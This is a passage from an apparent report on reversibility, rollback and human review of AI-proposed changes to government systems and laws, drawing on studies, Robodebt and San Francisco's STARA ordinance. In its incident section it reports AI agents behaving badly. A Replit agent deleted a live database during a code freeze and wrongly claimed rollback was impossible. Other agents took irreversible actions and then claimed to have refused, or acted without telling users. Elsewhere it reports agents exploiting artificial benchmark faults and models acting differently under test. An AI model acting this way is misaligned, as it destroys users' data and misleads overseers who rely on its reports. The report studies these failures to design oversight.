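| Another writer edited a different paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Removed only the agent's edit |
| Another writer edited the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

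When a method left the file unchanged, a person would have to decide what to do with it. The tests didn't cover two writers editing at the same time, which often happens in a large agency. A pension agency would face the same problem if it restored Monday's database on Thursday, because it would lose three days of new claims, address changes and reports of deaths. If it had archived them, it could run them through the old program again.

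Restoring a checkpoint can't take back anything that has already left the system. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that returns an agent's files and working memory to an earlier point, but the tool can't undo requests the agent has sent to outside services. It does avoid repeating requests sent before the restore point, because it reads their results from a log instead of running those steps again.

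Restoring an AI agent from a checkpoint can make it repeat an action with outside effects, such as a payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent using simulated services and found that it repeated an action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ordinary programs avoid this problem by giving a retry the same reference number as the original request, so the receiving service can ignore the duplicate, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and may not reproduce the number. The test used one model, but Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions and related problems in 12 agent frameworks. They suggest keeping a separate log of irreversible actions and checking new requests against it after a restore, though they haven't yet built this.

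### Sagas

Compensation suits processes that send things outside the system. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long process, which they called a saga, into steps and writing a compensating action for each one. For example, moving a pensioner from an old program to a new one might involve four steps. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order (*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026).

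| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Close the record in the old program | Reopen it |
| 2. Open a record in the new program | Close it |
| 3. Notify the tax agency | Send a correction |
| 4. Pay the pension from the new program | Recover the payment |

If step 4 fails, the system sends the tax agency a correction, closes the new record and reopens the old one. If it reopened the old record first, both records would be open for a while and the pensioner might receive two payments.

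Compensating actions can fail too. If a saga has ten steps and each compensating action independently works 95% of the time, all ten will work only about 60% of the time. The correction may also arrive after the tax agency has used the first notice. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections are possible later, so engineers should put such steps as late as they can. In the example, payment comes last.

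### A rule against making things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of AI agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems without human help. The agents follow a rule that a repair must not leave the system in a worse state than before. To apply the rule, the software calculates a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity

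The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each kind of problem counts towards the system's score. Before a repair, the software records the system's state and score. An agent then runs up to 20 commands. If the score afterwards is the same or lower, the repair stands. If the score is higher or the system has crashed, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

In one example, a repair raises the score from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the software keeps the repair. In another, the score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the software restores the state that scored 15. The rule therefore allows things to get worse during a repair. That may be acceptable for a website but could be dangerous on a power grid, where failures can cascade within seconds.

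The rule also requires that each undo be exact and that only one agent change the system at a time. The software rejects actions it cannot reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every possible change is still a practical challenge, especially when a change affects outside systems.

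They tested the agents on 13 repair problems in a simulated cloud system, using GPT-4o, an older model.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed repair, then try another | 9 of 13 (69.2%) |
| Try another repair without undoing the failed one | 3 of 13 (23.1%) |
| Make only one attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) |

Retrying helped very little unless the agents first undid the failed attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system harder to fix. There were too few problems for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference between nine and three is large. The agents also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark. That result is weaker evidence because in eight problems they exploited artificial faults that disappeared when they restarted the affected parts, whereas many real faults would survive a restart.

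The score counts only problems that the monitoring detects. A payment program that underpays widows may run smoothly and trigger no alerts, so the rule would let the change stand.

### How little testing rollback gets

Backups and undo commands are common, but tests of whether they work are much rarer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions based on that information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted or what it cost. Even fewer offered ways to undo effects outside the agent. The review included a specific search for work on rollback, so it probably didn't miss a large body of it.

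Even a perfect restore often wouldn't be enough. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. An agency that restores its database without correcting the rule that damaged it will have the same problem.

The most direct check is to rehearse the undo. During a shadow run, engineers can install the new program, let it process some real inputs, return to the old program and compare the result with a copy that never changed. They should include a few days of later work, because without it the rehearsal would miss the failures in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

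### Repeal and reliance

Repealing a law often doesn't exactly reverse it, even on paper. If the US Congress replaces one law with another and later repeals the replacement, the original doesn't come back into force unless Congress provides for it. Repeal also doesn't undo what people did because of the law. Britain abolished its window tax in 1851, but some windows that owners bricked up to avoid it are still bricked up.

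People make plans that depend on a rule staying in place, and lawyers call this reliance. In 2012, the US government started Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let people who had come to the country unlawfully as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The government created DACA with a memorandum instead of a statute, so another memorandum seemed enough to undo it. The Trump administration tried to end DACA this way in 2017, when about 700,000 people were in the program.

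In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the administration had not ended DACA properly, partly because officials had failed to consider how people had relied on the program. Those in it had started degrees, careers and businesses, bought homes and had children. The government could still have ended DACA after weighing these interests, and it might have given people time to finish their courses or kept the protection from deportation without the other benefits.

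People come to rely on a law over time, so a law that a government could easily withdraw in its first month may be very hard to withdraw after five years. A published expiry date can slow this, because people who know that a benefit may end are less likely to take out a mortgage that depends on it. But the expiry date also makes the law a worse test of a permanent benefit. A government can also let existing recipients keep their status when a rule changes, as South Korea did for some firms when it changed its size test in 2015. This protects people who relied on the old rule, but it leaves part of that rule in force.

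### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm can remain after a government returns the money. The scheme was automated but used simple arithmetic, not modern AI. From 2015 to 2019, the government looked for welfare overpayments by dividing a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what people actually earned each fortnight, so averaging created false debts for people with irregular work.

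Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the other half. The yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the calculation would count A$500 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the scheme would claim an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The person would owe nothing, but would have to find old payslips to prove it.

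The government could stop the program quickly, but it was slow to accept that the program was wrong. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, ruled that averaging alone did not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method until November 2019. The time to detect a fault therefore has to include the time it takes someone with authority to accept the evidence.

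The government later refunded more than A$700 million to over 370,000 people. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. These payments couldn't undo years of anxiety or the effects of going without the money. A royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from the families of people who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme. Anyone who classed a false debt as "compensable" because the government could refund it would have missed the worst harm.

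### When an agent misjudges reversibility

An AI agent's judgment about whether it can undo something is unreliable. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

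The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In posts quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin said the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit said it would separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve its rollback tools and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

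This incident is known mainly from Lemkin's account, and a single case doesn't show how often agents make this mistake. Agents can also be wrong about what they have already done. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports cases in which agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Reviewers should therefore rely on system logs and a tested restore, not on an agent's description.

Knowing that an action is reversible can also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents on tasks in which they had incomplete information. In one version of the task, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. Of the agents that acted, most rarely told the user. A user who doesn't know about a possible mistake has no reason to undo it, which makes reversibility less useful.

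An agency could use software to block any action with no known way to undo it. Kang and colleagues tested such a block on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The largest improvements were for weaker models on airline tasks, while stronger models often did worse. These results suggest that blocking every action that is hard to undo also blocks useful work. The scores measure only completed tasks, so they don't show whether the block prevented enough harm to justify this.

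Such a block also needs a correct list of what is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft one for 536 software tools. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148. Of the new ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 marked the tool's effects as harder to undo, and six marked them as easier. Neither set is a reliable standard, but the amount of disagreement shows that the ratings depend heavily on judgment. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the result.

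### When later changes depend on earlier ones

A series of changes can become irreversible even if each one is reversible when made. Suppose a pension agency merges its separate fields for pensioners' home and mailing addresses into one. It keeps a copy of the old fields, so it can reverse the change. A week later it switches its letter-printing program to the new field, and then it starts sending that field to the tax agency.

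If staff restore the old fields now, the letters and the tax agency's data will fail. Staff have to reverse the later changes first, and the tax agency controls one of those changes. Thousands of pensioners have also entered new addresses in the merged field, and the records don't show which kind of address each one is.

Undo commands can also reverse the wrong change. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent save a change in Git, a widely used tool for tracking versions of files, and then had another contributor save a later one. The documented undo command cancels the latest saved change, so it cancelled the contributor's instead of the agent's. The contributor's file stayed on disk, but so did the agent's change.

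A change becomes harder to undo as more changes follow it, because one of them is more likely to depend on it. Suppose each later change independently has a 1% chance of depending on a particular earlier one. After k later changes, the chance that none of them depends on it is 0.99ᵏ. If a fault takes a month to appear, k is the number of changes made in that month, so a faster pace of change makes a dependency much more likely.

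| Changes per year | Later changes in a month | Chance that nothing depends on the faulty change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 96% |
| 500 | 42 | 66% |
| 5,000 | 417 | 1.5% |

An agency that accepts 5,000 AI-proposed changes a year would therefore almost never be able to reverse a month-old change without also reversing later ones. It can improve its chances by recording what each change depends on and by allowing no other changes to the same part of the system until the waiting period ends. But if many proposals affect the same few programs, most of them would have to wait.

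## Human review and approval of AI-proposed changes

Whether or not proposals have to wait, someone must decide which to accept. Simulations, shadow runs and undo plans give that person evidence, but not enough to decide whether a change is worth making. San Francisco made such decisions in 2025 and 2026 about a large package of changes to its laws, and public records show who decided what.

### The San Francisco ordinance

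San Francisco's codes and resolutions contain about 16 million words. Nobody knew how many commissions they had created or how many reports they required city departments to write. To find out, the City Attorney's Office worked with RegLab, a research group at Stanford University. RegLab had built STARA, a tool that uses language models to search a whole legal code for every provision of a given kind. Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Code Rot*. They developed the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

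The first test of STARA was on commissions, 113 of which city lawyers had already listed by hand. STARA found all 113 and more than 30 others, so the lawyers had missed at least a fifth of all commissions. This is good evidence that STARA misses little, but the 113 were probably the easier ones to find, and nobody knows how many commissions both searches missed.

STARA found 528 required reports. City lawyers worked out that an ordinance could change 488 of them. Most of the rest were in the city charter or came from ballot measures. The lawyers asked the department responsible for each report whether it still produced the report and whether the report still had a purpose. Some departments discovered duties they hadn't known about. In other cases, staff wanted to keep a report that looked obsolete, because it still helped with oversight.

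| Step | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the required reports | STARA | 528 reports |
| Work out which ones an ordinance can change | City lawyers | 488 reports |
| Choose what to cut | Departments, with city lawyers | 140 deletions (29%) and 34 modifications (7%) |
| Amend the ordinance and vote on it | Board of Supervisors | Some reports restored; passed 7 to 4 |

The AI, STARA, only searched for reports required by law, and people made every decision to delete a requirement. Mistakes in a search like this do little harm. If STARA missed a report, the requirement stayed in the law. If it flagged something that wasn't a report, a lawyer could discard it.

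#### The clerk's objection

The resulting ordinance was 362 pages long, and its title listed 113 kinds of reporting requirement. At a committee meeting on 18 June 2026, the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, who rarely comments on legislation, objected to it. According to the San Francisco Public Press, she said it was impossible to review and summarize the ordinance accurately in two days. Two eight-hour days would have allowed less than three minutes a page. Mission Local reports that the official summary left out some of the changes, and that Calvillo and a member of her staff sometimes couldn't tell what the text was changing.

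Supervisor Myrna Melgar ran the text through Claude to understand it. Melgar agreed with most of the changes but found some that deserved scrutiny, and asked if the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. On 30 June the sponsor, board president Rafael Mandelman, postponed the vote for two weeks.

On 14 July all 11 supervisors voted to amend the ordinance. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the amendments restored twice-yearly reports on sexual harassment complaints, figures on small businesses that win city contracts, and a requirement for the police and the district attorney to share domestic violence data with the Department on the Status of Women. The ordinance then passed by 7 votes to 4, and the board gave its final approval a week later. The two-week delay changed the result and did little harm, since the ordinance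 had already been pending for 13 months.

The package had also gone out of date while it was pending. Another ordinance had already abolished the equal pay reports, so the supervisors removed that section from the package, but this didn't bring the reports back. Melgar couldn't have learned this from the package alone, even with Claude's help.

It is unclear how many reports the final ordinance removed. Ho and colleagues say it deleted or consolidated 174, but the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) gives the same number for the original proposal, before the supervisors restored anything.

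#### Reports that reveal harm

The public lost nothing from some of the deletions. One report covered newspaper racks that the city had already removed. The Planning Department told the board that it didn't produce about half of its recurring reports and knew of no complaints about the missing ones. Apparently nobody noticed that one report it did produce overstated evictions by 1,600, or roughly 40%.

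A city uses other reports to discover problems. The ordinance cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, which Supervisor Jackie Fielder opposed on civil liberties grounds. If misuse can start at any time and only the audit would reveal it, the average wait for discovery rises from six months to two and a half years. The longer wait also makes other changes harder to reverse. A trial period wouldn't reveal the loss, because a city with fewer audits records fewer problems.

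The number of readers is therefore a poor test of a report's value. A report may matter only in the one year when it reveals something. Reviewers should ask who would find out, and how soon, if the thing it measures got worse, and how much staff time and money the report takes to produce. SIEPR's *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape* describes RegLab's later work with state governments, where one report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce, while others took a few hours and had thousands of views.

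### Housing, transportation and Virginia

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) gave the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) an AI tool to judge whether federal housing rules went beyond what the statutes required, a harder task than STARA's. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that officials had used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. An employee quoted by Ho and colleagues said that in a couple of places the AI had misread a rule's language and called it "outside of the statute" when it was correct. The employee gave no error rate, so the account doesn't show how common such mistakes were.

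A mistake by this tool could do more harm than one by STARA, because the agency could repeal a valid rule if the tool misread a statute and the reviewer didn't notice. The instructions to reviewers made such a repeal more likely. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that documents presented elimination as "the default case". Slides from HUD (2026) include a form that required reviewers who wanted a minor revision to enter the clause numbers and write out the new wording. A tired reviewer will tend to accept the default if correcting it takes more effort.

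The Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write rules. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the department didn't need perfect rules or even very good ones, according to meeting notes that ProPublica reviewed. "We want good enough," he said. The goal was to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. At a demonstration, Google's Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the rule.

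A plausible but wrong exception in the middle of a long rule is much harder to spot than a missing rule, which any lawyer would notice. Staff at the demonstration understood that they would be proofreading the AI's drafts. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in the previous year, including more than 100 lawyers.

Virginia made most of its regulatory cuts before it used AI, though it is often cited as a success for AI in this field. *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025) announced the AI review in July 2025, when agencies had already streamlined 26.8% of their regulatory requirements. Ho and colleagues put the eventual total at about 35%, so at least three-quarters of the cuts preceded the review. They credit the manual work of agency staff and criticize Virginia for using a new company that hasn't published its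 method of classifying rules. Their own tool is an alternative to that company's, so they have a reason to stress its faults, but the dates support the credit they give to staff.

They make a similar point about Ohio, which used software to help find more than 900 rules to rescind. Of these, 517 covered lottery games that Ohio no longer ran, as the state's lottery commission presumably already knew.

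### Speed, package votes and smaller bills

Officials who want to use AI to draft rules faster have a reasonable case, provided reviewers have time to find what is wrong with the drafts. Writing a complex federal rule can take years, and the old rule stays in force meanwhile, even if it is dangerous. A draft also has no legal effect until officials have reviewed it and the public has commented, so it doesn't need to be perfect. But DOGE's plan to repeal half of all federal regulations allowed only 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal, according to Ascher and Lewis in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. At that pace, ten people could review 100,000 repeals in a year.

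Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, argue that approving AI proposals this quickly would probably break US administrative law. Federal agencies have to consider the relevant evidence, respond to significant public comments and explain their reasons. An agency that relies on a mathematical model has to explain and defend the model's assumptions. Ascher and Lewis think an agency using a language model should likewise have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may do far more human review than DOGE's plan suggested. These duties apply to agencies, not legislatures, so they wouldn't have helped San Francisco's clerk.

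Ho and colleagues want AI to find obsolete provisions, people to judge them, and legislators to vote on them in packages. They propose that Congress create an independent commission to assemble the packages, which Congress would have to accept or reject without amendment. Congress has closed military bases this way since 1988, because every base had defenders who could block its closure if Congress voted on each base separately. They argue that cleaning up laws one at a time is also too slow. For example, a 2023 San Francisco ordinance meant to reduce reporting abolished two requirements and created a new one.

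Opponents of the San Francisco package wanted smaller bills. Supervisor Shamann Walton said the board should have divided the package and held a public process. Calvillo planned to return overly complex bills to the City Attorney's Office to be split into "bite-sized ordinances".

#### Testing the package vote

San Francisco's experience counts against a ban on amendments. City lawyers and departments had reviewed every provision before it went into the package, much as the commission would. The supervisors still agreed unanimously to restore several of the reports. Without the power to amend the ordinance, they would have had to reject the whole package or lose those reports, at least until they could pass another law.

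Ho and colleagues' commission would have the narrower task of dealing only with provisions that are obsolete or no longer work, without judging whether the underlying policy is good. This limit would exclude the surveillance audit if everyone agreed on what "obsolete" meant. But reviewers can disagree about what counts as obsolete, and a large package gives them many chances to be wrong. Suppose each of 174 changes has an independent 1% chance of being one that most legislators would reject if they understood it. The chance of at least one such change in the package is 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁴, or about 83%.

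Smaller bills would let a supervisor vote to abolish the newspaper rack report and keep the yearly surveillance audit. But splitting the 362 pages into ten bills wouldn't reduce the amount of reading, and it can hide connections. The city's lawyers had to look at five housing reports together to see that they might be combined into one.

Legislatures already have a procedure that could combine the two approaches. Many of them, including San Francisco's board, pass routine bills in a single vote on a "consent agenda", and any member can remove a bill for separate debate. For a package of changes, the clerk would publish the full list a month ahead, members would remove the ones they wanted to debate, and the legislature would accept or reject the rest in one vote. If members removed too many, the rules could require three of them to agree on each removal.

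The list should come from a program that compares the old and new texts word by word, because a direct comparison includes every change. A person or a language model summarizing 362 pages can leave something out. A lawyer would still have to explain what each change does.

RegLab has also drafted a model state law that would make reporting requirements expire automatically, which could reduce the need for packages. Such a rule needs someone to enforce it. In San Francisco, for example, the board's rules call for expiry dates on most advisory bodies, but a civil grand jury found in 2024 that more than three-quarters of them had none.

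### How evidence from several checks adds up

In San Francisco, the supervisors objected to changes that lawyers and departments had let through. Adding more checks might therefore help an agency catch almost every fault, but only if the checks don't miss the same ones.

Suppose an agency uses three checks, and each misses 10% of faulty changes. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

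0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of faults lie in a common blind spot, where every check fails. Each check still misses 10% overall, so it must miss a fraction m of the other faults, where

0.05 + 0.95m = 0.10, so m ≈ 0.053

The share that all three miss is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

| Number of checks | Faults missed if the checks are independent | Faults missed with a 5% blind spot |
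|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |

With three checks, the blind spot lets through 50 times as many faults. An agency that measured each check separately wouldn't notice, because each would miss 10% of faults with or without the blind spot.

The blind spot also makes passing several checks weaker evidence that a proposal is harmless. Suppose 2% of proposals are harmful and harmless ones always pass. A proposal that passes one check has about a 1 in 490 chance of being harmful. Passing three independent checks would lower that chance to about 1 in 49,000, but with the blind spot it falls only to about 1 in 980.

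#### AI reviewers

An agency may use AI to review AI-proposed changes, since it can read every page. If the reviewers run on the same model as the proposer, they were trained on the same text and may misread an old statute in the same way. Three such reviewers may catch few errors that one would miss. They may also share faults other than misreadings, such as behaving differently when a task looks like a test.

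Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, suggests asking a model the same question more than once and being more confident in the answer if the responses agree. This works for random errors: if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the model consistently misreads a clause, it will give the same wrong answer all five times.

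A model from another company is a better second reviewer than the model that proposed the change, though it probably learned from much of the same text. A check that uses different evidence is better still. For a change to a pension rule, that check could be a shadow run on real payments or a review by a caseworker who applies the rule every day.

People can also share a blind spot, sometimes because they have the same interests. Ho and colleagues mainly describe consulting the departments that write the reports, all of which save work when a report is cut. Some of the restored reports go to other bodies, such as the Commission on the Status of Women. Asking those recipients would have been a more independent check than asking another department that writes reports.

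An agency can estimate the blind spot its checks share by planting known faults in proposals and counting how many get past every check. If three checks each miss 10% of the faults, and their misses are independent, all three should miss about one fault in 1,000. If all three miss 50 in 1,000, about 5% of the planted faults are in a shared blind spot. The share among real faults may be higher, because people can plant only the kinds of fault they think of. They also need to keep a list of the planted faults so that they can remove every one before anything takes effect.

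### Limits on how many changes are pending

Ascher argues that agencies should use language models only as fast as people can review the output. Suppose an agency has five reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on proposals, and a careful review takes three hours. They can handle 50 proposals a week. If an AI system submits 100, either half of them wait or the reviewers spend half as long on each.

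Suppose 2% of proposals are harmful, and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones in three hours but only 60% in an hour and a half.

| Proposals reviewed per week | Time for each | Harmful changes approved per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 hours | 5 |
| 100 | 1.5 hours | 42 |

The agency would approve about twice as many good changes and eight times as many harmful ones. The catch rates are invented, but an agency could measure its own by planting faults.

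A limit on pending proposals protects the reviewers' time. If at most 100 can be pending and each takes two weeks to decide, the agency decides at most 50 a week. The people running the AI system then have to choose which proposals to submit. A lower limit also gives reviewers fewer combinations of proposals to check.

The limit should count individual changes rather than bills, because an agency can avoid a limit on bills by bundling changes together. San Francisco's 174 changes, for example, took up a single agenda item. Pending proposals should also expire after a few months, so that someone must recheck them against the current law or software before resubmitting them. That check would have revealed earlier that San Francisco's equal pay reports were already gone.

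Limits also delay useful changes. An agency can reserve some capacity for urgent ones, such as security fixes. It can also review proposals before it needs them, as the Dutch grid operator TenneT does with its shortlist of switching plans.

Ascher advises against using a language model where checking its answer would take as much work as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits a particular court decision, but would have to repeat the whole search to check a claim that it fits every relevant decision.

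### Who signs for what

A single signature on a 362-page package doesn't show what the signer checked. An agency can instead ask several people to sign separate statements, each about something that the signer is in a position to know. For an AI-proposed change to a benefits rule, these might be:

| Statement | Who signs |
|---|---|
| The published list includes every change in the text | The lawyer responsible for the draft |
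| The statute allows the change | A second lawyer, who has read the statute and not only the AI's account of it |
| The tests ran as planned, and these are all the failures | A tester from outside the team that proposed the change |
| Staff can run the new rule and return to the old one | The manager of the benefits program |
| People who rely on the old rule have had a chance to object | The official who contacted them |
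| The expected benefits justify the risks | The minister or agency head |

An AI reviewer's approval can support any of these statements, but it can't replace the official's signature. Ascher and Lewis point out that US courts have long held agencies responsible for decisions they make with the help of computers. A court or a legislature can question the official who signed, and the official can lose their job.

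People who sign off on a change need enough time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse. Without these, they take the blame for decisions they couldn't influence. Ascher recommends that they also see the prompts given to the model. If someone asked the model for reasons to repeal a rule, it probably supplied some, whether or not the rule should be repealed.

Reviewers can start approving proposals out of habit, particularly when most proposals are good. If 2% of proposals are harmful, the chance that 500 in a row are all harmless is about 0.004%. A reviewer who has approved 500 in a row has therefore almost certainly approved a harmful one, and the agency should find out why before sending that reviewer more proposals.

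Grid operators may have only minutes to act, which is not enough time to collect six signatures. Engineers can sign most of the statements in advance for each plan on a shortlist. The operator on duty then only has to confirm that the grid's current condition matches the one the engineers approved the plan for. For software, the person who approves a staged rollout should also sign its stopping rules.
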